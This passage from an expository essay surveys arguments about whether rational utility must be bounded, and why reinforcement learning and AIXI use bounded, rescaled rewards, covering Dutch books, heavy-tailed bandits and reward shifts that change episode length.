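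Critics of the proposal object that some people give such games a small positive probability and can say which they would choose. The revised theory has to leave out those preferences. This is necessary only for an agent with unbounded utility, because an agent with a bounded utility function can rank all of Savage's acts without contradiction. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* removes the bound by dropping the requirement that the agent can compare every pair of acts, so for some pairs, its agent may neither prefer one act nor be indifferent between them.

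### A lottery that is better than itself

Savage's axioms are strong, and a critic might suspect that the bound comes from some technical detail. However, a similar contradiction follows from three premises that mention neither a utility function nor a complete ranking:

- **Antisymmetry.** The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded preferences.** There is a baseline outcome and an endless sequence of better ones. The agent prefers a half chance of the first of these, and otherwise the baseline, to the baseline for certain. It also prefers a half chance of each later outcome to the one before it for certain.
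- **Dominance.** If someone replaces every part of a mixture of lotteries with something the agent prefers, the agent prefers the new mixture. This holds even if the mixture has infinitely many parts.

An agent whose utility is linear in vaccine doses meets the second premise with the outcomes 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. For example, it prefers a half chance of 3 doses, which averages 1.5 doses, to one dose for certain. The first two columns of this table describe a lottery.

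| Doses | Probability | A replacement the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | a half chance of 1 dose |
| 1 | 1/4 | a half chance of 3 doses |
| 3 | 1/8 | a half chance of 9 doses |
| 9 | 1/16 | a half chance of 27 doses |
| … | … | … |

By dominance, the agent prefers the lottery with all the replacements to the original. But each replacement yields nothing half the time, so the new probability of 0 doses is 1/2. The probability of 1 dose is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the probability of 3 doses is half of 1/4, or 1/8. These probabilities and all the others are the same as in the original lottery. The agent therefore prefers the lottery to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

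### Weaker forms of dominance

The dominance premise is the obvious one to reject. Someone might hold that all infinitely good lotteries are equally good, so improving every part of one does not make the whole better. They can still accept the weaker principle that replacing each part of a mixture with something at least as good produces a mixture at least as good as the original.

A second proof, which compares two lotteries, assumes only this weaker principle, along with unbounded preferences and transitivity. It also assumes that if M is better than nothing, then M for certain is better than a chance of M.

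| Doses | Probability in L | Probability in M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 2/9 | 8/27 |
| 3 | 4/27 | 16/81 |
| 9 | 8/81 | 32/243 |
| each later prize | 2/3 of the one before | 2/3 of the one before |

L is the same as a 3/4 chance of M and a 1/4 chance of nothing, so the agent must prefer M to L. But we can turn L into M without making it better at any step. We first replace the single dose with nothing, which raises the probability of nothing to 5/9. We then pair each remaining prize with an equal probability of nothing and replace the pair with the next smaller prize for certain. For example, a half chance of 3 doses becomes 1 dose, and a half chance of 9 becomes 3. These replacements lower the probability of nothing from 5/9 to 1/9, and the result is M. L is therefore at least as good as M, which contradicts the preference for M.

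An agent that considers all infinitely good lotteries equally good avoids this contradiction by rejecting the premise about chances. It then doesn't care whether it gets M for certain or with a one-in-a-million chance.

If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, the proof does not need the premise about chances, and it needs only a very modest form of dominance. If every part of a mixture is at least as good as some fixed outcome, then so is the whole, and likewise for "at most as good". Consider a lottery with these results, in units of utility:

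| Utility | +1 | −2 | +7 | −14 | +31 | −62 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | … |

Each result is twice as likely as the next. If we pair +1 with −2, the pair averages (2 × 1 − 2)/3 = 0. Every later pair, starting with +7 and −14, also averages 0, so the lottery is at most as good as 0. But we can also leave +1 on its own and pair −2 with +7. This pair averages (2 × (−2) + 7)/3 = 1, as does every later pair, starting with −14 and +31, so the lottery is at least as good as 1. By transitivity, 0 is at least as good as 1.

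People who think there is no limit to how good the world could be usually think the same about how bad it could be, so this version is the hardest for them to dismiss.

### Excluding the lotteries or changing the rule

All three proofs use a lottery with infinitely many outcomes. The simplest way to block them is to allow only beliefs that give positive probability to finitely many outcomes. But someone who can keep listing larger and larger possible universes, each plausible, does not have such beliefs. A finite list also gives probability zero to everything not on it. A more drastic option is to stop representing uncertainty by probabilities, but its supporters would have to develop a replacement that still leads to sensible choices.

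A defender can also keep the infinite lotteries and reject dominance for them. A linear agent that plays the St. Petersburg game is always disappointed by the result. Perhaps principles that compare lotteries part by part hold only for lotteries that cannot disappoint in every outcome. But with two-sided utilities, the agent must then accept that a mixture can fail to be as good as a fixed outcome even when every part of the mixture is at least that good.

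The proofs also assume that two gambles with the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) mentions a 2009 result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane that this assumption is itself incompatible with unbounded utilities, given a few modest further assumptions. In related work, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that an agent can value some unbounded gambles above their expectation without exposing itself to a sure loss. For example, a gamble that pays $1 for each toss of a fair coin, up to and including the first heads, is worth $2 on average. An agent could price it at $3, and nobody could guarantee the agent a loss by combining this price with its prices for bounded gambles. But an agent that gives up the assumption that gambles with the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good may have to prefer one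 of two such gambles to the other.

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* proposes instead that rationality only requires agents to avoid stochastically dominated options. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of utility, and more likely to reach some level. This rule ranks the Petrograd game above the St. Petersburg game, because the Petrograd game is more likely to pay at least $3 and no less likely to pay at least any other amount. The rule cannot rank a lottery above itself, because a lottery is never more likely than itself to reach any level.

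The drawback is that the rule leaves many choices open. A 99% chance of a million units does not stochastically dominate a single unit for certain, because it is less likely to yield at least one unit. Tarsney answers that agents are also uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains, and that this uncertainty can settle the comparison.

Suppose an agent cares about the total number of units, and the background amount is 3 units above or below its average on a typical day, following a two-sided exponential distribution. A 50% chance of 3 more units then stochastically dominates 1 more unit for certain. But if the chance is below about 28%, the gamble doesn't dominate the certain unit, however large the prize. The rule therefore allows even an agent with unbounded utility to refuse long shots, but doesn't require it to. An agent that accepts them can still run into the next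 problem.

### Learning how a gamble turned out

Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, who values money linearly and owns a ticket to a St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket to a second St. Petersburg game, played with a different coin, in exchange for her ticket. Lin takes a $50 taxi ride to make the swap. At the stranger's door she learns that the second coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so the stranger's ticket is worth only $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

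Lin could have predicted this. However the second coin landed, its prize would have been finite and she would have kept her own ticket, so she would have been better off staying at home.

If Lin thinks ahead, she loses money in a different version of the story. The stranger plans to visit her, tell her how her ticket turned out, and then offer to swap tickets for $100. Lin knows that she will accept once she learns that her ticket's prize is finite. But before the visit, paying $100 to swap one unresolved ticket for another looks like a bad deal, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She would have done better to attend and keep her ticket.

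Lin violates an extension of Savage's sure-thing principle. The usual principle applies to finitely many events, exactly one of which will happen. If an agent likes A at least as much as B given each event, it must like A at least as much as B overall, and if it also strictly prefers A given one of them, it must strictly prefer A overall. Russell and Isaacs extend this to countably many events (ones that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), calling the result the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Lin prefers the second ticket given any result of the first coin, and the first ticket given any result of the second coin, so the extended principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

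An agent with bounded utility always satisfies the extended principle. Its expected utility for an option is the weighted average of the expected utilities given each event, even if there are infinitely many events.

Their case for the extension is that the best arguments for the finite principle do not depend on the number of events. People who violate the finite principle sometimes choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another. They may also pay to avoid information, or reject advice from a better-informed friend with the same preferences. Lin does the same kinds of things. Learning the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers is also ordinary, as when someone looks out of a window without a finite list of everything that might be outside.

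This argument for a bound is stronger than the common appeal to the intuition that it is foolish to pay a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Russell and Isaacs distrust such intuitions because people are bad at valuing large numbers. In one experiment, people asked about saving 20,000 birds were willing to pay no more than people asked about saving 2,000.

The extended principle rules out any endless sequence of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline. This does not quite require utility to be bounded, because one thing can still be infinitely better than another. In the paper's example, Maggie considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, relative to staying at home. She always picks the option with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties.

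Maggie's preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity condition, so a single number per outcome cannot represent them. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) proves a theorem that covers such cases. If preferences are complete, transitive and consistent with the countable principle, they correspond to ranked lists of numbers, as in the earlier result about dropping continuity. Here, though, the lists may be infinitely long, and every entry is bounded. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, a single bounded utility function is enough. The argument therefore supports a bound on each entry, but it supports a bound on utility as a whole only for agents that accept continuity.

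### Bets that lose for certain

The philosopher Vann McGee published another argument for a bound in 1999, based on a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers favourable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe a version in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers an agent with linear utility the following bets.

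| Bet | Loses | Wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails comes on toss 1 | $9 if it first comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it first comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if it first comes on toss 3 | $45 if it first comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |
| … | … | … | … |

Otherwise, the bet is void. Each bet has a positive average gain, and the average gains add up to $2. But an agent that takes all the bets loses exactly $1 whatever happens. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for instance, it wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3.

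After the first ten bets, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069 and the same chance of breaking even. Otherwise it loses $1. Each further bet makes the possible win about twice as large and half as likely. The average gain keeps rising towards $2, but once the agent has taken all the bets, it has no chance of winning.

*Trust in Bayes* points out that the argument works for any utility that grows without limit, because the bets can be in units of utility. The argument fails if utility is bounded. As the win becomes less likely, the amount it can add to the agent's expected utility then shrinks toward zero, so a series of bets that each raise expected utility cannot end in a certain loss.

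McGee concedes that nobody can place infinitely many bets, but thinks it would be surprising if people were rational only because they make finitely many choices.

Arntzenius and his co-authors reject the assumption that someone who considers each bet favourable must consider the whole package favourable. In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them, but God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece makes her better off whatever else she takes, yet taking them all is a disaster. Her utility can be bounded, since there is only one apple, so a bound does not protect an agent from every infinite series of attractive choices.

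If Eve decides on all the pieces at once, she should compare whole sets of pieces, and taking all of them is worse than taking none. The same goes for McGee's bets, where an agent can accept the first million bets and refuse the rest. The drawback of this reply is that no choice is best, because accepting a million and one bets would have been better.

If the agent must decide on bets one at a time, Arntzenius and colleagues recommend that it bind itself in advance to stop at some point. An agent that cannot bind itself, and whose present choice doesn't influence its later ones, will take every bet and lose. They accept this and hold that such an agent is unlucky, not irrational. They also accept that an agent with unbounded utility can sometimes choose its own preferences. In a game like Lin's, it can choose which ticket's result to hear, and it will then prefer the other ticket.

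Russell and Isaacs reply that the apple case does not excuse Lin. Every plan that keeps Eve in the garden is worse than some other plan, so she can't avoid choosing a plan that she could improve on. Lin, however, could have stayed at home, and no other plan was certain to beat that. The claim that an agent is merely unlucky if it can't control its later choices would excuse Lin, but it would equally excuse people who violate the ordinary sure-thing principle in finite cases, so a theorist who relies on it loses one of the main arguments for expected utility theory.

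With a large enough supply of money and people, a similar loss can occur even if everyone has bounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues split each of McGee's bets among many people, so that each person risks only $1 for a possible win of more than $2. Anyone whose utility is linear over a few dollars should accept, even if their utility is bounded. But the group is still certain to lose $1.

### Preferences that are not up for grabs

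Some defenders of unbounded utility reply that the utility function is "not up for grabs". In their view, decision theory should tell people how to pursue what they care about, and if someone wants to live longer without limit, a theorem can't show that they are wrong to want it.

Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. An agent with bounded utility would keep the dollar once the chance was small enough, however many years were offered. Methuselah's utility must therefore be unbounded, but his preferences seem perfectly coherent.

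McGee found a bound hard to believe, despite his Dutch book. He argued that if utility is bounded, a person should give up a thousand years of happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided the happiness starts far enough in the future. Russell and Isaacs note that this assumes the Snickers bar adds the same utility however good the person's future is.

These examples make a bound less plausible, but they don't show which premise of the impossibility proofs is false. Someone who defends unbounded preferences still has to reject another premise, such as dominance for infinite mixtures or the requirement to rank every lottery. A supporter of the bound can reply that preferences count as a moral or practical ideal only if they are consistent. On this view, Methuselah is wrong about what he would want after thinking it through.

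Russell and Isaacs find Methuselah's preferences reasonable, but someone could offer him a gamble over lifespans on which he would stake any finite number of years, and he would then face Lin's problems. They say they are "not sure what to think".

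## Why sequential agents are given rewards in a fixed range

Researchers who study agents that act over many steps usually assume bounded rewards for mathematical reasons, whatever they think about rational preferences. Bounds help keep the value of each long-term plan finite, so an agent can compare plans, and they help it estimate those values from a limited number of observations.

### The bound and the discount

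Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, make the standard assumptions that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the discount factor γ is below 1. The return is then highest if the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − γ), the limit given earlier.

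The discount also limits how far ahead the agent has to look. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. All rewards after the first 1,000 steps together add at most γ¹⁰⁰⁰/(1 − γ), or about 0.004, to a return that can reach 100.

Bounded rewards don't guarantee a finite total over an endless task unless later rewards are discounted. Without a discount, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 1 at every second step both have an infinite total, so their totals give no reason to prefer the first. Ending the task after a fixed number of steps also solves this, since rewards of at most 1 add up to at most H over H steps.

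Discounting without a bound on rewards does not guarantee a finite return either. If γ is 0.9 and the reward doubles at every step, the discounted rewards grow by a factor of 1.8 per step and their sum is infinite. The discount also does not reduce the first reward, so if that reward is the prize of a St. Petersburg game, the agent's expected return is infinite for any γ.

Bounding the rewards guarantees a finite discounted return, but some unbounded rewards also have one. For example, if the reward k steps from now is k and γ = 0.9, the return is γ/(1 − γ)² = 90.

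### How repeated updates find the values

In the Bellman equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the best action in the next state, where a state is a situation the agent can be in. Each value therefore depends on others that the agent doesn't know yet. A method called value iteration starts with arbitrary guesses for the values, uses the equation to calculate new guesses from them, and repeats.

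Suppose a robot with a full battery collects a can, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves the battery empty. It then recharges, which gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, the value of the full state is 1 plus 0.9 times the value of the empty state, and the value of the empty state is 0.9 times the value of the full state. The table shows what happens to two starting guesses for these values.

| Updates | Guess A (full, empty) | Guess B (full, empty) | Largest difference |
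|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 20, 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 1, 0.9 | 17.2, 0.9 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 1.81, 0.9 | 1.81, 15.48 | 14.58 |

The largest difference shrinks by a tenth with every update, and both guesses approach 5.26 for the full state and 4.74 for the empty one.

The same thing happens in general. Suppose two sets of guesses differ by at most d for any action in any state. The update adds the same reward to both, so the reward doesn't affect the difference between them. The values of the best next actions also differ by at most d, because changing each number in a list by at most d changes the maximum by at most d. Averaging over the possible next states keeps the difference within d, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd.

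Mathematicians call such an update a contraction in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two sets of values by their largest difference. Only one set of values at a finite distance from the guesses can therefore solve the equation, because if there were two, an update would leave both unchanged but would also have to bring them closer together.

Bounded rewards ensure that the initial guesses are a finite distance from the true values. If every guess starts at 0, it is off by at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, about 920 updates are enough to bring every guess to within 0.01 of the true value. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of updates needed does not depend on how many states or actions there are.

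If there are infinitely many states, the equation can also have false solutions. Suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the agent always moves to the next one, and every reward is 0. The true values are all 0. But with γ = 1/2, giving each state n the value 2ⁿ also satisfies the equation, because half of 2ⁿ⁺¹ is 2ⁿ. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 2, which rules out this solution. If rewards could grow with n, the true values might grow too, and we would need another way to rule out false solutions.

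### Weighted distances for unbounded rewards

Economists often need unbounded rewards. A common method is to divide the difference between two value estimates in each state by a weight, and to use the largest result as the distance between the estimates. Suppose state n gives a reward of n and leads to state n + 1, with γ = 0.9. The true value of state n is 10n + 90, which has no upper limit, but it is always less than ten times a weight of n + 10. This weight grows by at most 10% per step, so an update multiplies the weighted distance by at most 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, which makes it a contraction again, although a slower one.

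The weight must not grow too fast. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (Toda, 2023) gives the usual condition, that the weight's expected growth factor stays below 1/γ in every state, and shows that, roughly speaking, it is enough for average growth to stay below 1/γ. Suppose the weight grows by 20% in a boom and shrinks by 10% in a recession, and each period is equally likely to be either. With γ = 0.9, booms violate the usual condition, because 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08, which is above 1. The average growth factor is 1.05, and 0.9 × 1.05 is 0.945, so Toda's condition holds.

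Rewards with no lower limit are harder to handle. In a standard model of saving, the reward is the logarithm of consumption, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends the weight 1 + |log k| for this model, where k is the agent's capital. However, an agent with plenty of capital can consume almost nothing, and its reward is then far lower than the weight allows. The weight therefore works only if the model rules out such choices. *Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform* (2020) notes the general difficulty and instead transforms the problem into one with bounded values.

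### How the range determines the number of samples

So far the agent has known the rewards and the chances of reaching each state. A learning agent has to estimate averages from samples, and Hoeffding's inequality says how many it needs. If independent samples lie in an interval of width R, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of N samples is within ε of the true average as long as

N ≥ R²·ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

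If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent needs 738 samples to estimate the average reward to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If they lie between 0 and 10, it needs 73,778 for the same precision, because the number of samples grows with the square of the range. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 has a similar effect on estimates of the return, since for rewards between 0 and 1 the return's widest possible range rises from 10 to 100.

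The number of samples an agent needs depends on the range of its rewards relative to the differences it must detect. Dividing all the rewards by 10 would not save any samples, because a difference of 0.05 between two actions would become 0.005, and the agent would need ten times the precision to detect it.

Without a bound on rewards, no number of samples is enough to estimate every action's average reward reliably. Suppose an action gives a reward of a million with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise nothing. Its average reward is 1, but an agent that tries it 738 times has a 99.9% chance of seeing only zeros, in which case it can't tell the action from one that never gives a reward.

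The range is a crude measure because it doesn't reflect how often extreme rewards occur. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 but their variance is only 1, about 4,600 samples are enough for the precision that required 73,778 under Hoeffding's inequality.

### Learning from heavy-tailed rewards

Financial returns and network delays can have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but still too frequent to ignore. Researchers study learning from such rewards mainly in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between a few options with unknown average rewards. They measure performance by regret, the expected reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best option.

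A common strategy is to choose the option with the highest estimated average plus a margin for uncertainty, so that the agent keeps trying options it knows little about. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) shows that the plain average is a poor estimate when rewards can be extreme, because a single extreme reward can badly distort it. If the rewards are known only to have finite variance, reducing the chance of a large error from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000 can take about 100 times as many samples with the plain average, but roughly two and a half times as many with better estimators.

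One of these is the median-of-means. The agent divides its samples into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. Suppose it observes rewards of 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1,000, 1, 2 and 1. The plain average is 112. The averages of consecutive blocks of three are 1, 333.7 and 1.33, so the median is 1.33.

Another estimator is the truncated mean, which counts a reward as zero if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with the number of samples, so the estimate still approaches the true average. An agent that uses either estimator still pursues the original, unbounded rewards, whereas capping the rewards themselves at a fixed level would change which option has the highest average.

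With these estimators and a known limit on the variance, the agent's regret grows no faster than with bounded rewards, apart from constant factors. If the variance is infinite, the estimators still work if the average of |X|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, where X is the reward. The agent then needs more samples to tell similar options apart. If the best option's average reward is higher than another's by Δ, the regret from choosing the other option is proportional to (1/Δ)^(1/ε). When Δ = 0.1, this factor is 10 for ε = 1 and 100 for ε = 1/2. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this increase.

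The agent still needs to know how heavy the tails are, because the margin for uncertainty depends on it. Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, calculated how much not knowing increases regret. If the variance is finite but has no known limit, the regret of an algorithm that balances its worst-case performance against its performance on easy problems grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. With bounded rewards, it can grow as √T, even if the agent doesn't know the range. Over a million rounds, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, before constant factors. They differ because an option that has given low rewards so far may still have a rare, enormous one, so the agent has to keep checking.

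Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, identify a condition that avoids this problem. After 1/p tries, an agent has often not yet seen an event of probability p. They require that such events contribute no more to the best option's average reward than a fixed multiple of the typical error in the agent's estimate. If the agent knows this multiple and how rare the events covered by the condition are, its regret grows only with the logarithm of T, even if rewards have a finite average but no finite higher moments. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret on all such problems without being told these two numbers. Even when the agent knows them, the constant multiplying the logarithm can be exponential in 1/Δ.

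Their condition concerns only unseen high rewards. An agent that hasn't yet seen an option's rare large reward may abandon the option and never discover its mistake. Missing a rare large loss matters less, because the agent will overrate the option, try it again and eventually see the loss. An upper bound on rewards can therefore help even if there is no lower bound. *Quantile of Means* (2026) has a result of this kind for agents that minimise losses over several steps. The losses can be arbitrarily large but never negative, with finite but unknown variance. If the expected total loss per episode is also limited, the regret guarantee is the same as for bounded losses, up to constant factors.

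Other work extends the bandit results to agents whose actions affect later states. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) explains that a standard algorithm using plain averages eventually explores at random, because its margins for uncertainty outgrow the average rewards. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses robust estimates to achieve regret that grows as T^(1/α) when the average of |loss|^α is finite, for α between 1 and 2. This holds even if an adversary chooses the distributions of the losses, as long as the agent knows how its actions lead from state to state. All these methods need a finite average, so they don't help an agent facing a St. Petersburg game.

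### AIXI's rewards

The Bellman equation above assumes that the agent can recognise its current state, an assumption that AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier, doesn't need. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by the universal prior, and updates the weights as it observes more. It follows the policy with the highest expected return under this mixture. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, stress that this policy is optimal only on average over environments, and that no computer can run AIXI exactly.

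The value of a policy is

V = Σₜ Σₕ γₜ · r(h) · P(h)

Here h runs over all histories of t steps, r(h) is the reward at the last step of h, and P(h) is the probability of h if the agent follows the policy. The discount weights γₜ don't have to be powers of a single number, but their sum must be finite. If rewards are between 0 and 1, as is usual, the return can't exceed this sum, so dividing by the sum puts the return between 0 and 1 too.

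*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* showed that, under the universal prior, AIXI would have no finite expected values to compare if its utility function were computable and unbounded, so the bound does more than simplify the mathematics.

### A bounded utility with no best policy

The general utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter give AIXI need more than a bound, because a bound ensures that every policy has a finite expected utility but not that a best policy exists.

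In their example, the agent has two actions, waiting and stopping. If it first stops at step t, it gets a reward of 1 − 1/t, and all other rewards are 0. Rewards are not discounted.

| First stop | Utility |
|---|---|
| step 1 | 0 |
| step 2 | 0.5 |
| step 10 | 0.9 |
| step 100 | 0.99 |
| never | 0 |

The utility lies between 0 and 1, but stopping one step later is always better. Choosing the stopping time at random doesn't help, because the expected utility is still below 1 and the agent could get more by stopping at a late enough fixed time. An agent that keeps waiting for the better reward never stops and gets nothing.

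Wyeth and Hutter require utility to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility. This excludes cases like the example, where an agent may still end up with 0 or almost 1 however long it has waited. A discounted return with bounded rewards is always continuous, because later rewards can add only a little. If the example's rewards are discounted with γ = 0.9, the agent does best to stop at step 4.

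Continuity ensures that there is a best policy if there are finitely many possible actions and percepts (what the agent receives from the environment at each step). Let V be the lowest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds. At each step, at least one of the finitely many actions still allows expected utilities arbitrarily close to V, so the agent can always choose such an action. In the example, an agent that does this waits forever and gets a utility of 0, even though utilities near 1 remain possible at every step. Continuity rules this out because policies that agree for long enough must have almost the same expected utility.

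A discontinuous utility function can still have a best policy. For example, an agent's utility might be 1 if it never presses a button and 0 otherwise. This function is discontinuous because no finite history guarantees a utility of 1, as the agent could always press the button later, but the best policy is never to press it.

### Why continuity implies a bound

As stated earlier, continuous utility functions are bounded if there are finitely many actions and percepts. The proof is short and relies on the set of infinite histories being compact.

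1. Suppose a continuous utility function u has no upper bound. With two actions and three percepts, for example, a history can begin in six ways. If u were bounded over the histories that begin in each of these ways, the largest of the six bounds would apply to all histories. So there is a first step after which u is still unbounded.
2. The same argument applies to the second step, the third and so on. Choosing such a step each time produces an infinite history h, and u is unbounded over the continuations of every finite beginning of h.
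3. But u(h) is a finite number, and continuity requires that some beginning of h determines the utility to within 1. Every continuation of that beginning then has a utility of at most u(h) + 1, which contradicts step 2.

The same argument with −u shows that u has a lower bound.

The proof works only if the number of possible percepts is finite. If a percept could be any whole number, an agent's utility could equal the first number it sees. That utility function is continuous, because the first percept determines its value, but it has no upper bound.

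A bounded utility function need not be continuous, as the waiting example shows. The utility of the earlier can-collecting robot, 1 − 1/(1+n) for n cans, is also discontinuous if the robot can go on forever, because after any number of steps without a can, its utility could still end up at 0 or close to 1. The utility becomes continuous if the robot counts only the cans it collects before a fixed deadline, or if cans count for less the later it collects them.

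## Affine rescaling and the position of zero

Rewards and utilities between 0 and 1 are only a convention if the original values have known limits. If a utility function u lies between m and M, the positive affine map

u′(x) = (u(x) − m) / (M − m)

brings every value into that range. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) derives it in two steps: subtracting the worst outcome's utility moves that outcome to 0, and dividing by the best outcome's new utility moves the best one to 1.

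The expected utility of a lottery L with probabilities pᵢ becomes

Σ pᵢ·(u(xᵢ) − m) / (M − m) = (EU(L) − m·Σ pᵢ) / (M − m) = (EU(L) − m) / (M − m)

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every lottery's expected utility goes through the same subtraction and division, so the better of two lotteries stays better. Suppose utilities run from −20 to 80, and an agent prefers a sure outcome with utility 40 to an even gamble between the two extremes, which averages 30. After rescaling, the sure outcome has utility 0.6 and the gamble 0.5.

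The limits don't have to be exact. If the true values run from 0 to 10 and an engineer divides them by 100, they all end up in the bottom tenth of the interval, but the agent's choices stay the same.

The utility function must still be bounded to begin with, because no positive affine map can make an unbounded function bounded. Even with bounded values, rescaling can change behaviour if an agent's rewards can stop, if the scaling constants change while it learns, or if it adds up rewards from several goals.

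### Tasks that can end

Suppose an engineer replaces every reward r with a·r + c. Without discounting, the return G of an episode with n steps becomes a·G + c·n. This is harmless if every episode has the same length. If the agent can affect n, a positive c encourages it to prolong the episode and a negative c encourages it to end the episode sooner.

For example, a cleaning robot has ten steps to reach its dock. Docking gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, an ordinary step gives −0.5, and a collision gives −1. The engineer rescales this range from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], so an ordinary step now gives 0.25 and docking still gives 1.

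| Behaviour | Original return | Rescaled return | Rescaled return with 0.5 for each unused step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docks on step 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Docks on step 10 | −3.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Never docks | −5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The original rewards make the robot dock as soon as it can. With the rescaled rewards, it does best to wait until the last step to dock, and never docking is better than docking early. The engineer overlooked the steps after docking, which originally counted as 0. The map turns 0 into 0.5, and giving each of those steps 0.5 restores the original order.

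An agent that learns its rewards from people's preferences can have this problem even if nobody rescales them. If people compare equally long stretches of behaviour, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so their answers don't reveal the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the constant can then determine whether the agent tries to end the task. One remedy it describes is to add endless steps with a reward of 0 after each task ends, which fixes the position of zero.

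Some algorithms for imitating demonstrations favour long or short episodes for the same reason. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test in which an agent can either move between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always learns negative rewards will do well on the second version by ending the episode early, even if it has learned nothing else about the task.

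*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both biases in experiments with GAIL, an imitation algorithm. With positive rewards, the agent never learned the task and always continued until the time limit. Negative rewards worked better when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, negative rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes.

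In robotics, simulations often stop when a robot leaves the desired range of positions, which usually speeds up training. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows that a controller minimising costs can move a simulated pendulum out of range to avoid further costs. Engineers can prevent this with a penalty for stopping or an "alive bonus" for every step before the end. The bonus is an added constant, so here the shift corrects the behaviour.

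### Missing probability as death

Zero also has a special role for AIXI. Some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it perceives nothing and takes no actions.

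They prove that missing probability is equivalent to a chance of entering a state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. For any environment with missing probability, they construct a second one that assigns this probability to a death percept, which then repeats forever with reward 0. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities. The rewards before death have the same probabilities in both environments, and those after death add only zeros, so every policy has the same value in both.

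Subtracting a constant from every reward now matters, because the subtraction doesn't apply to the missing probability. Martin and colleagues show this for an agent that knows its environment and has one action that leads to certain death and another whose value isn't 0. No percept can follow the fatal action, so every term in its value has probability 0, and its value is 0.

- If rewards are never negative, the other action must have a positive value, so the agent avoids certain death.
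- If rewards are always negative, every action that leaves some chance of survival has a negative value, so the agent chooses certain death.

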